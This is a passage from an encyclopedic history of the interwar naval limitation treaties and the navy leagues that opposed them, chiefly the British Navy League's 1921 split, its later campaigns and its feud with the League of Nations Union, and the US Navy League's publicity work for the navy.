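# Navy leagues and the organized opposition to naval disarmament between the world wars

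## What were the naval treaties, and who took sides over them?

Between 1922 and 1936 a series of treaties limited the world's largest navies, chiefly those of Britain, the United States and Japan. People at the time called this disarmament, but the treaties set ceilings on warships, and some ceilings were high enough to allow new building. Peace societies in all three countries campaigned for the limits. Their opponents, the big-navy side, were a loose grouping of navy leagues, patriotic societies, veterans' and reservists' associations, shipbuilders and serving officers.

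A navy league is a civic society, formally independent of government, that campaigns for a strong national navy. The first leagues were founded a generation before the treaties and pressed their own governments for more ships. After 1922, they faced a limit that their governments had agreed to with foreign powers.

### The Washington Treaty

The wish to save money was a major cause of the first treaty. Fanning (1994), in *Peace And Disarmament*, a history of the negotiations in the three countries, notes that the navy was the largest expense in both the Japanese and American postwar budgets. In November 1921 the US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, brought the naval powers together in Washington and opened the conference with a detailed plan to immediately stop building battleships.

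Five powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922. The text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), deals mainly with capital ships, meaning battleships and battle cruisers. It allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. These limits set the 5:5:3 ratio that the three main powers argued over for the next fourteen years, and gave the United States parity, or equal strength, with Britain in capital ships. Apart from a few named exceptions, no power could lay down a new capital ship for ten years from 12 November 1921, and none could build one above 35,000 tons. The United States, Britain and Japan also promised not to add bases or fortifications on most of their Pacific islands, which froze the defences of the Philippines and Guam but not those of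 Hawaii or Singapore. The treaty was to run until the end of 1936, and a power that wanted to leave then had to give two years' notice.

Fanning calls the building holiday a sham because Britain and the United States turned some of the ships marked for scrapping into aircraft carriers. That seems harsh, since the treaty allowed each power two such conversions and the race in battleships did stop.

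### Why cruisers became the quarrel

The delegates at Washington failed to agree on total tonnage for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France insisted on 90,000 tons of submarines, and Britain then refused to limit cruisers and destroyers, its main defence against submarines. Hughes settled for limits on individual ships. No warship other than a capital ship or carrier could exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns above eight inches, but a navy could build any number of ships within those limits.

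A cruiser is a fast, lightly armoured warship that scouts for the battle fleet, raids enemy trade or protects its own country's. Most had displaced between 6,000 and 7,500 tons, but now every navy began to build up to the treaty's 10,000-ton limit. The resulting ships, armed with eight-inch guns, became known as treaty cruisers. Time magazine complained in 1927 that the "limitation" had produced a new kind of super-cruiser. Fanning shows that American planners had proposed 10,000-ton cruisers in 1920, before the treaty, and that the General Board, the senior officers who advised the US Secretary of the Navy, had recommended the figure to Hughes. Because the treaty froze battleship building, the cruiser was the most powerful surface warship that a navy could still build freely. Japan began four of the large type in 1923. That same year, the British naval staff recommended seventeen and the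 General Board asked for sixteen. Congress was slower, and no American treaty cruiser was afloat when the next conference met.

The British and American navies had sound geographic reasons for wanting different cruisers. American officers had few bases in the Pacific and planned for a war against Japan on its far side, so they wanted a cruiser that could steam 10,000 miles. They also wanted the eight-inch gun, which fired a 250-pound shell, while the six-inch gun fired a 100-pound one. The British Admiralty had trade routes to guard all over the world, so it preferred many smaller ships with six-inch guns. A general move to the six-inch gun would also have suited Britain because several dozen ships of its large merchant fleet could mount such guns in wartime.

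Parity made these preferences hard to reconcile. The Americans demanded a fleet "second to none", partly so that Britain could never again obstruct their shipping with a blockade, as it had in the First World War. British spokesmen replied that Britain needed an absolute number of cruisers, whatever other navies had. But that number did depend to some extent on other navies. In May 1927 Admiral Beatty, the professional head of the Royal Navy, told the cabinet that it was seventy. Winston Churchill asked whether Beatty would give way if the Americans and Japanese insisted on matching it. Beatty said no, because he had worked out the figure from the estimated strength of the other powers.

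### Geneva, London and the end

President Calvin Coolidge called the three powers to Geneva in June 1927 to extend the ratio to smaller classes of warship. France and Italy stayed away. The American delegation proposed 250,000 to 300,000 tons of cruisers each for the United States and Britain. The British wanted the ratio to cover only heavy cruisers and had in mind a total of about 608,000 tons. Naval officers dominated the early talks, and the diplomats rarely felt able to overrule them on technical points. The conference broke up on 4 August without a treaty. Hall (1982), in a thesis on naval limitation from Geneva to 1936, dates the low point of Anglo-American relations to the months that followed.

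A new American president, Herbert Hoover, and a new British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, tried again in London in 1930. The treaty of 22 April (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*) resolved the deadlock by splitting cruisers into two classes by gun size. The United States was allowed more heavy cruisers and Britain more light ones. Britain's total cruiser allowance was about 5 per cent larger, a difference both governments could accept.

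| Tonnage allowed | United States | British Empire | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (1922) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 |
| Aircraft carriers (1922) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 |
| Heavy cruisers (1930) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Light cruisers (1930) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers (1930) | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines (1930) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

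The London Treaty also extended the battleship holiday to the end of 1936 and took nine more capital ships out of the battle fleets, leaving Britain and the United States with fifteen each and Japan with nine. France and Italy signed but were not bound by the tonnage limits in the lower half of the table. The treaty therefore included an escape clause that let any of the three main powers exceed its limits if it judged that shipbuilding by a country outside those limits threatened it. The other two could then build in proportion.

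Japan came to London demanding 70 per cent of the American figure, both in heavy cruisers and in the smaller classes taken together. According to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*, the Japanese government accepted 60 per cent in heavy cruisers in return for roughly 70 per cent overall. The Americans softened the heavy cruiser limit by agreeing to finish only fifteen of their eighteen ships by 1935 and to spread the last three out to 1938, so Japan would stay near or above 70 per cent for most of the treaty's term. This did not satisfy the naval staff in Tokyo, and a political crisis followed.

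On 29 December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington Treaty. Its ambassador, Saito, explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Japan wanted to end the whole system of ratios. Japan had invited the other powers to give notice jointly, but none had accepted. Hull (1934) replied for the United States with "genuine regret" in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*. Japan then demanded parity, Britain and the United States refused, and the Japanese delegation left the next London conference. A 1936 treaty, whose text the National Library of New Zealand holds, still capped the size and guns of individual ships, but Japan was not a party to it. The limits on whole fleets lapsed on 31 December 1936.

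### Why officers objected

In 1921 the General Board asked for a navy equal to Britain's and twice the size of Japan's, according to a Kansas State University history. Hughes overruled it and accepted a five-to-three ratio with Japan. Most American naval officers opposed the result, and the promise about Pacific bases angered them as much as the ratio. Captain Dudley Knox, the best-known critic, argued in *The Eclipse of American Sea Power* (1922) that the United States had given up the means of defending the Philippines and that Japan had made no matching sacrifice. Fanning thinks Knox was right about the strategy, but that Hughes and President Harding probably knew the American public would never pay for that defence, with or without a treaty. Captain William Pratt, the officer most active at the conference, accepted the technical criticism but supported the treaties because he thought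 better relations in the Pacific were worth more.

British objections were about protecting sea lanes. The Admiralty accepted the battleship ratio, but its officers resented cruiser parity with the United States, which had no comparable empire to supply. After 1930 they complained that the fifty cruisers they were left with could not protect routes for which they had once requested seventy.

Japanese officers judged the ratios against their war plan, which was to wear down an American fleet on its long voyage west and then destroy it in one decisive battle. At 60 per cent of American strength they would face a fleet 1.67 times as strong as their own, and at 70 per cent one 1.43 times as strong. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, a US State Department telegram of 1921, Hughes quoted the Japanese navy minister's claim that Japan's geographical position entitled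 it to slightly more than 60 per cent, but the minister signed for 60. Asada (1993), in *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty*, traces how opposition then grew among officers, above all on the Naval General Staff, against their superiors in the Navy Ministry. By March 1930 newspapers were reporting this opposition. The American ambassador, Castle, in *The Ambassador in Japan (Castle) to the Acting Secretary of State*, forwarded a Tokyo report that Admiral Kato Kanji, chief of the Naval Staff, had objected to the prime minister about a 60 per cent ratio in heavy cruisers and a halt to new submarines.

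American officers, meanwhile, thought the London terms gave Japan too much. Each navy measured its safety by its margin over the other, so no ratio could have pleased both. Any treaty was bound to leave some officers ready to testify that it endangered their country, and the navy leagues would make good use of their testimony.

### Where navy leagues came from

The model for navy leagues was Britain's Navy League, which grew out of an 1894 newspaper scare about the state of the fleet and held its first formal meeting in January 1895. Fleming (2016), in *The Imperial Maritime League*, lists its aims: to teach the public how much Britain depended on imports, to present naval spending as insurance, to recruit from all classes and to take the navy out of party politics. The league ran local branches and public meetings, sent questions to parliamentary candidates and from 1896 made Trafalgar Day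 an annual celebration. Most members preferred this kind of public education, but an influential minority wanted to supervise the Admiralty and attack it when necessary. In 1908 some of that minority left to found a rival league. The same disagreement returned in 1921, when the Navy League briefly accepted arms limitation and split over it.

The British league had 14,000 members in 1901. Germany's Navy League, founded in 1898, was the mass organization of the period, and Fleming observes that British patriotic societies stayed small compared with their German counterparts. The American league followed in 1902. According to the Navy League of the United States' *New York Council*, prominent New Yorkers met at the New York Yacht Club that November with the encouragement of President Theodore Roosevelt. The National Diet Library's catalogue record *海軍協会* (1998) dates Japan's Kaigun Kyokai, or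 Navy Association, to 1917.

The Navy League was at its height during the British naval scare of 1909, when the Liberal cabinet was divided over whether to order four or six dreadnoughts, the new all-big-gun battleships. After weeks of public alarm about German shipbuilding, the cabinet settled on eight. *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain*, a history of the country's navy and air leagues, credits the Navy League with "considerable influence over government naval policy" during the crisis. Fleming is more doubtful. He argues that pressure groups rarely moved ministers directly, and that the league's part in the decision is hard to measure because the cabinet could not agree on a naval policy.

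### The two sides

The main bodies on the peace side were these:

- The League of Nations Union (LNU), the largest British peace society, supported the League of Nations and disarmament by international agreement. It was moderate and well connected, with the Conservative politician Lord Robert Cecil among its leading members.
- The National Council for Prevention of War (NCPW) was the Washington clearing house of the American peace groups. Frederick Libby, a Congregationalist minister who had become a Quaker, ran it.
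- The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom campaigned against militarism under the social reformer Jane Addams.
- The League of Nations Association of Japan had good access to ministers but lived partly on government money. The Foreign Ministry gave it 100,000 yen in 1924–25.

On the big-navy side, the British and American navy leagues worked closely with naval officers and regularly produced fleet comparisons, speeches and ceremonies. The American league had allies in patriotic societies such as the Daughters of the American Revolution and the National Security League, in the veterans of the American Legion, and in steel and shipbuilding firms. Japan's navy league mattered less. Fanning attributes this to the power of Japanese naval officers inside the government, which was already so great that they hardly needed a civilian lobby. The Imperial Military Reservist Association,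 with branches of former conscripts and reservists across the country, gave the Japanese opposition its mass membership.

The word "pacifist" caused much confusion between the two camps. Absolute pacifists reject all war and usually want armaments abolished. Addams's league belonged to this wing, and a women's conference she led at The Hague in December 1922 called for universal disarmament on land, at sea and in the air, declaring that there was "no practicable half-way measure". Most supporters of the naval treaties, however, accepted that their country needed a navy and hoped to make it smaller and cheaper by agreement with its rivals. The LNU's report of 1926 proposed limiting cruisers to 6,000 tons and battleships to 10,000, which would have left many warships afloat. Charles Schwab of Bethlehem Steel approved of the American government's course at Washington, and most American businessmen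 came to support disarmament in the hope of lower taxes.

Big-navy campaigners often made no distinction between pacifists and other supporters of naval limits. Knox used "arm chair pacifists" for anyone who opposed naval building. The label was unfair to most of its targets, but it had some basis, because the two groups worked together. Libby was a pacifist, and the council he ran lobbied Congress for limits that fell far short of what he believed in. In Japan, perhaps the most active disarmament group was the Society of Friends, many of whose members were pacifists. Opponents who wanted to present a modest treaty as the first step towards an undefended coast could usually find a real pacifist among its supporters.

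## Why did the British Navy League back limits in 1921 and then turn against them?

In January 1921, ten months before the Washington conference opened, the Navy League called for a naval conference. Its executive committee had spent more than a year reconsidering the league's purpose, and the Evening Post's *The Navy League* (1921) reports its conclusions. The committee argued that no maritime power threatened civilization now that the German fleet was gone. If one country claimed command of the seas, the others had to accept it or build against it. The committee considered even the phrase "adequate navy" dangerous, because a navy is adequate only by comparison with other navies, and comparison leads to competition. New inventions would make existing ships obsolete sooner, but governments would then compete in the new types. The committee saw an international agreement as the only alternative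 to competitive building. It wanted Britain and the United States to issue the invitations together, and it wanted most of the delegates to be seamen who had held high command, since it thought sailors cooperated more readily than other people.

That last idea looks poor in light of the Geneva conference, which failed after naval officers dominated the early talks. The rest fairly describes the problem the treaties tried to solve, and it came from an organization that had spent 25 years demanding more ships.

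The chairman, V. Biscoe Tritton, and the general secretary, Rear-Admiral Ronald Hopwood, were behind the new policy. The league had been unsure of itself since 1919. *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain* quotes its annual report for that year, which blamed this on the loss of the German fleet as a rival, the new League of Nations, the attitude of the United States and the absence of a declared British naval policy. The leaders decided to avoid controversy and politics for the time being. Supporting a conference was a bolder step, but it suited a country that was short of money and tired of war. The Spectator (1921), which had demanded more ships against Germany, warmly welcomed the change. In New Zealand, the Hokitika Guardian's *Naval Policy* (1921) saw the league's conversion as a reason to hope for an agreement.

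### The revolt

Many in the league were appalled. By early March 1921 five senior members had resigned from the executive committee, and there was dissent in many branches. The quarrel grew worse in the autumn, as governments prepared for the Washington naval conference. In October the executive set out its views in a letter to The Times, and Patrick Hannon resigned. Hannon was a Conservative MP who had been the league's general secretary before and during the war. He told a colleague that the league had become a "bedraggled and demoralised kitchen-maid of the League of Nations Union". Arnold White, a naval journalist who had served the league for about twenty-seven years, thought it had apparently become a branch of the League of Nations.

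The connection that so angered them was slight, since Hopwood had joined a League of Nations sub-committee in a private capacity, after the executive assured him it had no objection. But the complaint about policy was serious, and in January 1922 the Navy League's Grand Council passed a vote of no confidence in the executive.

The two sides met again at the annual meeting on 10 March, described in the Otago Daily Times's *The Navy League* (1922). The Duke of Somerset had just resigned as president. Tritton thanked President Harding for calling the Washington conference and insisted that the league had never abandoned its founding principle of adequate protection for British subjects and commerce. He said that Hannon had supported the committee's resolutions, and helped to draft many of them, until he lost a vote. Hannon replied that the committee had completely reversed its policy. White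 demanded Hopwood's resignation. Another critic complained that the league's motto had changed from "Keep Watch" to "Service and Sacrifice", and asked whether that meant sacrificing the country's interests. Admiral Lowther Grant, a former naval attaché in Washington, defended the executive on grounds of cost. He said that if high taxes and unemployment continued, there would be something close to a revolution, and then "good-bye to the navy altogether".

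Hannon was right that the policy had changed. In January 1921 the committee warned that talk of an "adequate navy" would inevitably lead to competition. A year later Tritton defended the same policy as a plea for adequate protection.

Even so, the executive won the votes that day. White withdrew his motion to reject the annual report after a very close show of hands, when Tritton threatened to count proxies. The meeting then carried a motion from the Bristol branch to undo the January vote, so the branches clearly did not all side with the rebels. Hannon could not vote, because only branch delegates and honorary vice-presidents had that right.

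The executive could not raise money. Tritton had personally covered an overdraft of £645 and would not continue to do so. One council member said the league needed guarantees of about £2,000 to avoid liquidation. Colonel Buchan, a committee member, offered £100 and asked nineteen others to match him, but nobody did. The committee agreed to stay for one more month while it looked for a solution.

The closest study of these events, the naval historian Duncan Redford's *Collective security and internal dissent* (2011), traces the split to the leaders' decision to stop campaigning for British naval supremacy. By the winter of 1921–22 they were too busy with the resulting revolt to pay much attention to the Washington Treaty itself. Redford sees the episode as evidence of both the collapse of British navalism (the popular movement for sea power) and the difficulty lobbying organizations have in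 adapting when the world changes. "Collapse" seems too strong, given how quickly the league resumed campaigning. The empty collection plate in March 1922 supports his second point. Tritton and Hopwood had good reasons for their policy, but the league's donors had joined to support a different one.

### The return to opposition

In June 1922 the Grand Council revised the league's constitution, making its primary aim "complete naval protection" for British subjects and commerce everywhere. *The Empire's Navy*, a newspaper report of the meeting, adds that the league would try to raise an endowment of £100,000. The Duke of Sutherland became president and Sir Cyril Cobb chairman.

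Sutherland and Cobb (1922), in *The Navy League*, wrote that they did not question the Washington Treaty agreements in any way and expected Britain to keep them. But they recalled from one of Balfour's speeches at Washington that Britain never had more than seven weeks' food in hand, and argued that submarines and aircraft would make it harder than ever to bring in more. The Nelson Evening Mail's *The Navy League* (1922) reports that a branch chairman in New Zealand concluded that, because the treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, the league should see that the empire had enough of them. This position let the league accept the treaty that had nearly destroyed it and still campaign for ships.

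Ramsay MacDonald's first Labour government gave the league a cause in 1924 by suspending work on the naval base at Singapore, which Britain's main fleet needed to operate in the Far East. The league sent a protest to all its branches and to the newspapers. Lord Curzon, Leo Amery and Winston Churchill spoke at its public meeting, and Stanley Baldwin, the Conservative leader, wrote that he was delighted with its stand. Cobb accused Labour of lacking "a proper sense of Empire". The Daily Herald, the main Labour newspaper, called the league a "band of fanatics". The issue suited the divided league well because the decision was Britain's alone, so members could attack it without reopening their quarrel over treaties. It also brought leading Conservatives onto the league's platform.

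The league's position at Geneva in 1927 was even more comfortable, because the Conservative government also refused to give way on cruisers. That year's Grand Council meeting welcomed any agreement that would reduce friction between nations, but claimed that Britain had an "inalienable right" to decide its own naval strength. The league's president was now Lord Linlithgow, a former civil lord of the Admiralty. He said that those who wanted Britain to take off its armour in an armed world were either imbeciles or in the pay of its enemies.

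In 1928 governments signed the Kellogg–Briand Pact, renouncing war as an instrument of national policy. The league's executive ruled that the league's policy would not change. Its journal, The Navy, warned that such documents became "Scraps of Paper" once a nation decided on war, and that the pact would encourage people who wanted to cut the fleet. The second prediction was accurate. By early 1930 the Labour First Lord of the Admiralty, A. V. Alexander, was citing the pact as the reason Britain could now manage with fifty cruisers, after claiming to need seventy in 1927.

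### London, 1930

Alexander's figure became the league's main target when MacDonald, again prime minister, prepared for the London conference. On 15 January 1930 Lord Bridgeman, First Lord in the previous government, spoke at a special league meeting. According to the New Zealand Herald's *Cruiser Strength* (1930), he asked why a pact that so many countries had signed should lead only Britain to reduce its cruisers. He said the league would welcome an agreement if other countries made concessions too.

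Churchill was the main speaker at a larger meeting on 26 February, during the conference. The Post's *British Navy* reports his argument that it was bad diplomacy to announce the cut to fifty cruisers before the conference opened, when Britain could have traded it for concessions. That was a fair criticism. He was less convincing when he treated the Admiralty's figure of seventy as a scientific judgment that only politics could have changed. Admiral Beatty had told him in 1927 that the number depended on the strength of other navies. Churchill concluded that Britain should set its own naval requirements, and the meeting resolved that there should be no further reduction.

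Part of the government wanted Churchill to make this speech. In a letter of 22 February, quoted in *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain*, he told Lord Balfour that the Foreign Office had informally sent him word that a speech "threatening the Government if they gave way any more would be extremely ...". Churchill promised "a good hearty kick". This is only his own account, but he had little reason to invent it in a private letter to a former prime minister. The Foreign Office probably wanted loud opposition at home to help British negotiators persuade the other delegations that Britain could concede no more.

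Ashburton Guardian's *Naval Strength* (1930) reports that the LNU pushed the other way early in March, calling for a large all-round reduction and appealing to MacDonald to use his full authority to get one. After the treaty was signed, the LNU's chairman, the classical scholar Gilbert Murray, said cheerfully that the party opposed to agreement was beaten in Britain, the United States and Japan alike (League of Nations Union, *Minutes of the Eleventh Annual Meeting of the General Council*, 1930). Its members, he thought, "fight like a minority" and speak and feel like one too. Murray conceded that the limits were very high and that shipbuilding would increase enormously if all three powers built up to them, but he thought it practically certain that none of them would.

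In November 1930 Commander Denny, now the league's general secretary, told his committee that the Admiralty would like the league "very much to emphasise" that Britain should build the full tonnage the treaty allowed. Murray had understood the limits as a ceiling that governments would stay well below, but the naval staff wanted the public to see them as a target. The league campaigned on that line for the next few years.

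The league and the Admiralty both found the arrangement useful. Serving officers could not easily appeal to the public over the heads of ministers, but the league could. Beatty thought it "wholly desirable" that such a body should exist, and another sea lord, Ernle Chatfield, said that without the Navy League "we should have to create one". By the early 1930s every admiral of the fleet, active or retired, had agreed to be an honorary vice-president. The league's leaders worried about how this looked, and when they needed a new chairman in 1933, the president wanted a civilian politician rather than a distinguished naval officer. The league sometimes criticized the Admiralty, but the two usually wanted the same thing on the treaties.

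### Lord Lloyd and the last conferences

Lord Lloyd, the president who wanted a civilian, succeeded Linlithgow in 1930. He was a diehard Conservative, a former governor of Bombay and high commissioner in Egypt, and one of the first in his party to call for rearmament. Linlithgow's parting advice was to avoid jingoism and anything that might make the league look "cranky". Lloyd did not always follow it, but he worked much harder than his predecessors and rarely missed a committee meeting.

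The Wanganui Chronicle's *The Annual Meeting* (1932) describes the league's work under Lloyd, who considered lectures in schools among its most important functions. More than 200 public schools (Britain's older private schools) had just asked for a speaker. Denny's talks to Rotary clubs had gone so well that the league was releasing him for a year to lecture. Lady Lloyd said the league had to convert three kinds of "heretics": people who took the navy for granted, like the electricity in their houses; people who had caught the "infant bacillus" of the LNU; and people who thought that only the government could do anything. Viscount Lymington, who later chaired the league, moved that the Admiralty should let nothing stop it from having all the ships it was allowed by 1936.

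By then fifty-nine nations had gathered at Geneva for the World Disarmament Conference, which covered armies and air forces as well as navies. The league wrote to MPs and newspapers to demand the largest fleet the London Treaty allowed. It also objected to having treaties at all, and in its New Year message for 1933 it complained that they "fettered and bound" a right the nation had exercised since the Saxon kings. The two demands were less contradictory than they seem, because while the treaty lasted, building up to its limits was the most the league could realistically ask for. Few other organizations in Britain campaigned against the conference. Germany walked out in October 1933, and the delegates adjourned for good in June 1934.

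The next agreement, in June 1935, put the league in an awkward position because Britain accepted a German fleet 35 per cent the size of its own. News of German submarine building had already alarmed many members, but Lloyd held back their calls for faster British construction, and The Navy was slow to comment on the agreement. Lloyd did attack it in the House of Lords, because the government had not consulted France or Italy and because "Naval security was far more important than naval limitation". But the Admiralty liked the agreement, which committed Germany to a small, balanced fleet that the Royal Navy could contain. This may be why the league was much quieter about it than it had been about the London treaty.

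The Navy League was louder before the second London conference, which opened in December 1935. It wrote to the newspapers, held lectures, and issued a pamphlet called Watch the Naval Conference, with money from the right-wing newspaper owner Lady Houston. Even then, Lloyd told the league's committee that its campaign should not embarrass the British delegates. In its 1936 New Year message, the league declared that Britain "must be free to build the ships we need". A few weeks later Rear-Admiral Henry Thursfield, a league member and naval correspondent of The Times, assured the committee that the Admiralty was alert to the danger of further limits and that none were likely. Lloyd then advised the league to say less until the government had published its defence plans. The March 1936 White Paper stressed the navy's overwhelming importance, and the treaty signed that month set no limits on the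 size of fleets. The league claimed much of the credit, though *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain* finds no specific decision on disarmament that the league directly influenced.

### The quarrel with the League of Nations Union

Lloyd told the 1932 meeting that the LNU was the league's greatest opponent. The two societies had the same kind of audience, in schools, clubs and local meetings, and Lloyd complained that his speakers encountered the union's teaching wherever they went.

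Their longest dispute was over whether the LNU wanted Britain to disarm alone. In December 1927 P. R. C. Groves, the head of the Air League, a sister society for air power, sent Lord Robert Cecil a draft statement against unilateral disarmament, hoping the LNU would support it. Cecil declined, replying that the service leagues wanted to keep the navy and air force at full strength for the present, while the LNU wanted peace through international cooperation. These aims were different, though not necessarily in conflict. The Navy and Air Leagues published their memorandum in The Times in February 1928, warning that "extremists" might come to dominate the LNU. In July Groves demanded that the LNU's General Council publicly reject unilateral disarmament. John Hills, the acting chairman, answered that the LNU did not support it and had already made this clear.

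In 1931 the Navy League was still accusing the LNU of advocating one-sided disarmament. Headway, the LNU's journal, replied that the union had never done so, and in July it defined disarmament, wherever the word appeared in its pages, as reducing and limiting national armaments "by international agreement". But in 1936 the secretary of the Navy League's Kensington branch was still asking Cecil why the LNU had not protested against unilateral disarmament.

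On this point the LNU was right. Its official policy was consistent, and in 1930 it appealed to MacDonald for an all-round reduction. The accusation that it wanted unilateral disarmament survived partly because some of its members were outright pacifists, and partly because Labour governments had made cuts of their own at Singapore and in cruisers. Cecil later complained that his right-wing opponents thought the LNU "unpractical pacifism", while some on the far left called its members warmongers.

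Lloyd and Cecil took the argument to BBC radio in 1932. The argument was often bitter elsewhere. Lloyd had told a Conservative club in a 1931 lecture that the LNU contained "many of the worst elements in our country", including friends of men who had refused to fight. Norman Angell, a well-known writer who supported the LNU, called the Navy League "scare-mongers", and Murray attacked its "purely nationalist outlook".

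Such language lost the league one of its best audiences. The Women's Institutes were local women's clubs that kept out of party and sectarian disputes. In 1934 their national executive stopped inviting Navy League lecturers because some had used institute meetings to attack the League of Nations and pacifism. Lloyd met the president, Lady Denman, and then her committee, but failed to change their minds and accused the federation of being pacifist. Lady Denman replied that members could organize a meeting for militarism or for pacifism, but not in the institutes' name. Her executive added that it had not founded the institutes as a platform for propaganda societies. Not every member had disliked the lectures. After one, the Somerset branches declared that "pacifist" could be the noblest of titles, but could also mean an obstinate idealism that would disarm only one side.

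### The Air League

The Air League went through a milder version of the Navy League's crisis about eight years later. Groves had committed it to a home air force equal to any within striking distance of Britain. In 1928 a colleague suggested replacing "equal" with "adequate", since many people found the aim too militaristic. Groves threatened to resign, and the proposal was dropped. After he left in 1929, the new chairman, Gerald Merton, wanted to attract members of a "more pacific frame of mind". J. T. C. Moore-Brabazon, a pioneer pilot, said the league had told people too often that they would be murdered in their beds, and that this no longer frightened them. The committee moved civil aviation to the top of its aims and in June 1930 agreed to support "the ideal of general disarmament".

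When Murray suggested that the Air League draw up a plan for international air disarmament to discuss with the LNU, several committee members objected to working with the LNU and the idea was dropped. Two committee members resigned in 1931 over what one of them called the Air League's "pacifist tendencies". In late 1932 the Air League wrote to every MP opposing air disarmament, and from 1933 its new secretary general, J. A. Chamier, led a campaign against proposals for an international air police force.

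Tritton's committee had changed its view of what caused arms races, whereas Merton's was mainly worried about the league's public image. The more cautious change did less damage. In both cases, though, the members who resigned were those who cared most about armed strength, and the policy did not last.

### Ties to the far right

Several leaders of the Navy League belonged to extreme right-wing groups. Lymington, its chairman from 1934 to 1936, was a prominent member of the English Mistery, an ultra-royalist and anti-democratic society, and met Hitler in 1931. He also belonged to the January Club, a discussion group close to Oswald Mosley's British Union of Fascists. Lord Sydenham, deputy president from 1926 to 1932, was a leading writer for a pro-German newspaper. Lloyd spoke at the January Club on condition that nobody published his speeches, and was reportedly somewhat willing to join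 Mosley's party. A group around the journal English Review proposed him as a "temporary dictator" to replace Baldwin. In the Air League, Chamier was reportedly a generous backer of Mosley's party. Lord Mottistone, the Air League's chairman from 1932, told the House of Lords that Hitler was "absolutely truthful, sincere and unselfish".

These politics reached a league platform at least once, in 1935, when Admiral Wilmot Nicholson and Captain Bernard Acworth lectured to the Kensington branch with uniformed fascists in the audience. The Jewish Chronicle accused both speakers of spreading anti-Semitic propaganda. The league distanced itself from the reported remarks, and Acworth later won a libel action against the newspaper.

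*Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain*, which assembles most of this evidence, interprets it cautiously. People joined such groups or attended their meetings for various reasons, and British fascism in the 1920s was often closer to hard-line Conservatism than to the Italian or German kind. Most of these sympathies stayed private, and their effect on what either league did is difficult to trace. The dates also count against a fascist explanation of the Navy League's policy, since the League was campaigning for Singapore in 1924, years before Mosley founded his party. Admiration for dictators did not make the leaders lenient toward Germany either. Most of them wanted Britain to rearm, and Lloyd, despite his connections, attacked the 1935 naval agreement with Germany.

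## How did the Navy League of the United States campaign, and why did it collide with President Hoover?

Between the wars, the Navy League of the United States worked mainly as a small publicity office in Washington, while the British Navy League relied on branches, school lectures and public meetings. In 1931 Time reported that civilians and retired naval officers gave the American league about $30,000 a year.

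The Navy League of the United States had always been close to the navy. Its account of its own founding names four men at the first meeting in 1902: a naval veteran of the Civil War, an officer of the New York naval militia, and two representatives of Naval Academy alumni, one of whom wrote editorials for the New York Herald. But the league entered the 1920s weakened. During the First World War it had quarrelled with the Secretary of the Navy, Josephus Daniels, who barred its representatives from navy ships and stations in 1917. After the war the public wanted fewer warships. When Senator William Borah proposed naval disarmament in December 1920, church groups, students, trade unions and business leaders soon supported him, according to *Sea Power Goes Celluloid* (Wadle, 2017), an article on the navy's publicity. This left the league with few potential recruits.

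William Howard Gardiner, who led the league's recovery and was its president by the time of the London conference, had never served in the navy. He had worked as a chemist and an electrical engineer, then made enough money in the utilities business to retire comfortably in Manhattan. His friends called him "the Admiral", which pleased him. Time wrote that he knew naval problems well enough for the General Board to welcome him as a colleague.

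His executive committee was small but well connected. It included a former senator, James Wadsworth, and two former assistant secretaries, Henry Breckinridge of the War Department and Theodore Douglas Robinson of the Navy. The railway magnate Arthur Curtiss James and the publisher of the New York Herald Tribune, Ogden Mills Reid, were also members. Most of them were Republicans, like every president between 1921 and 1933.

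### What the league did for the navy

The navy needed outside help because its own publicity was weak. Daniels had opened a press office in 1917, but it closed in September 1921 after postwar cuts. For several months, during which the Washington conference met, one junior reserve lieutenant handled public relations for the whole Navy Department. Many prominent officers concluded that they had lost the argument with the public, and in February 1922 Secretary Edwin Denby created an Information Section inside the Office of Naval Intelligence. It had fewer than six people, none formally trained in publicity. When nine destroyers ran aground off California in September 1923, killing twenty-three men, the section took more than a week to announce it.

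Officers, who called the navy the "silent service", also disliked publicity, and Congress disapproved of government agencies that promoted themselves. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Selling Sea Power* (2019), a review of Wadle's later book on the subject, doubts that the Information Section achieved much. The navy did better in Hollywood, where from 1929 a board of officers could demand changes to any film that needed the navy's ships.

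The General Board could not easily appeal to the public either. Price (1989), in *A Study of the General Board of the U.S. Navy, 1929-1933*, explains that the board existed only by order of the Navy Department and had no executive powers. The secretary could ignore its building programs, and officers who then took their case to the newspapers would be openly opposing their superiors.

The league gave naval officers a way around this. They supplied it with figures, often from General Board records, and the league passed these to congressional committees, friendly witnesses and newspapers. It did so when lobbying for the cruiser bill of 1928–29. Wadle's dissertation, *The Fourth Dimension of Naval Tactics*, concludes that the navy relied on the league and similar groups to lobby the public for a larger fleet. By 1931 the league was also writing speeches for admirals to deliver.

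The historian Charles Beard attacked this alliance in *The Navy: Defense or Portent?* (1932). He grouped naval officers, league members, shipbuilders and steel manufacturers together, and asked whether the civilian branches of government were really supreme over the military. A hostile review in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Book Reviews* (1932) accused him of spending most of the book impugning his opponents' motives and character. Beard was right that officers and the league worked together, but his case was weaker if he thought they controlled policy. Civilian leaders had overruled the General Board in 1921 and signed the London Treaty despite many officers' objections.

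### Who started Navy Day?

The league's best-known activity was Navy Day, which Americans first celebrated on 27 October 1922, Theodore Roosevelt's birthday. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Navy Day* (2015) repeats the usual account that the league wanted a day to honour the navy and chose the date.

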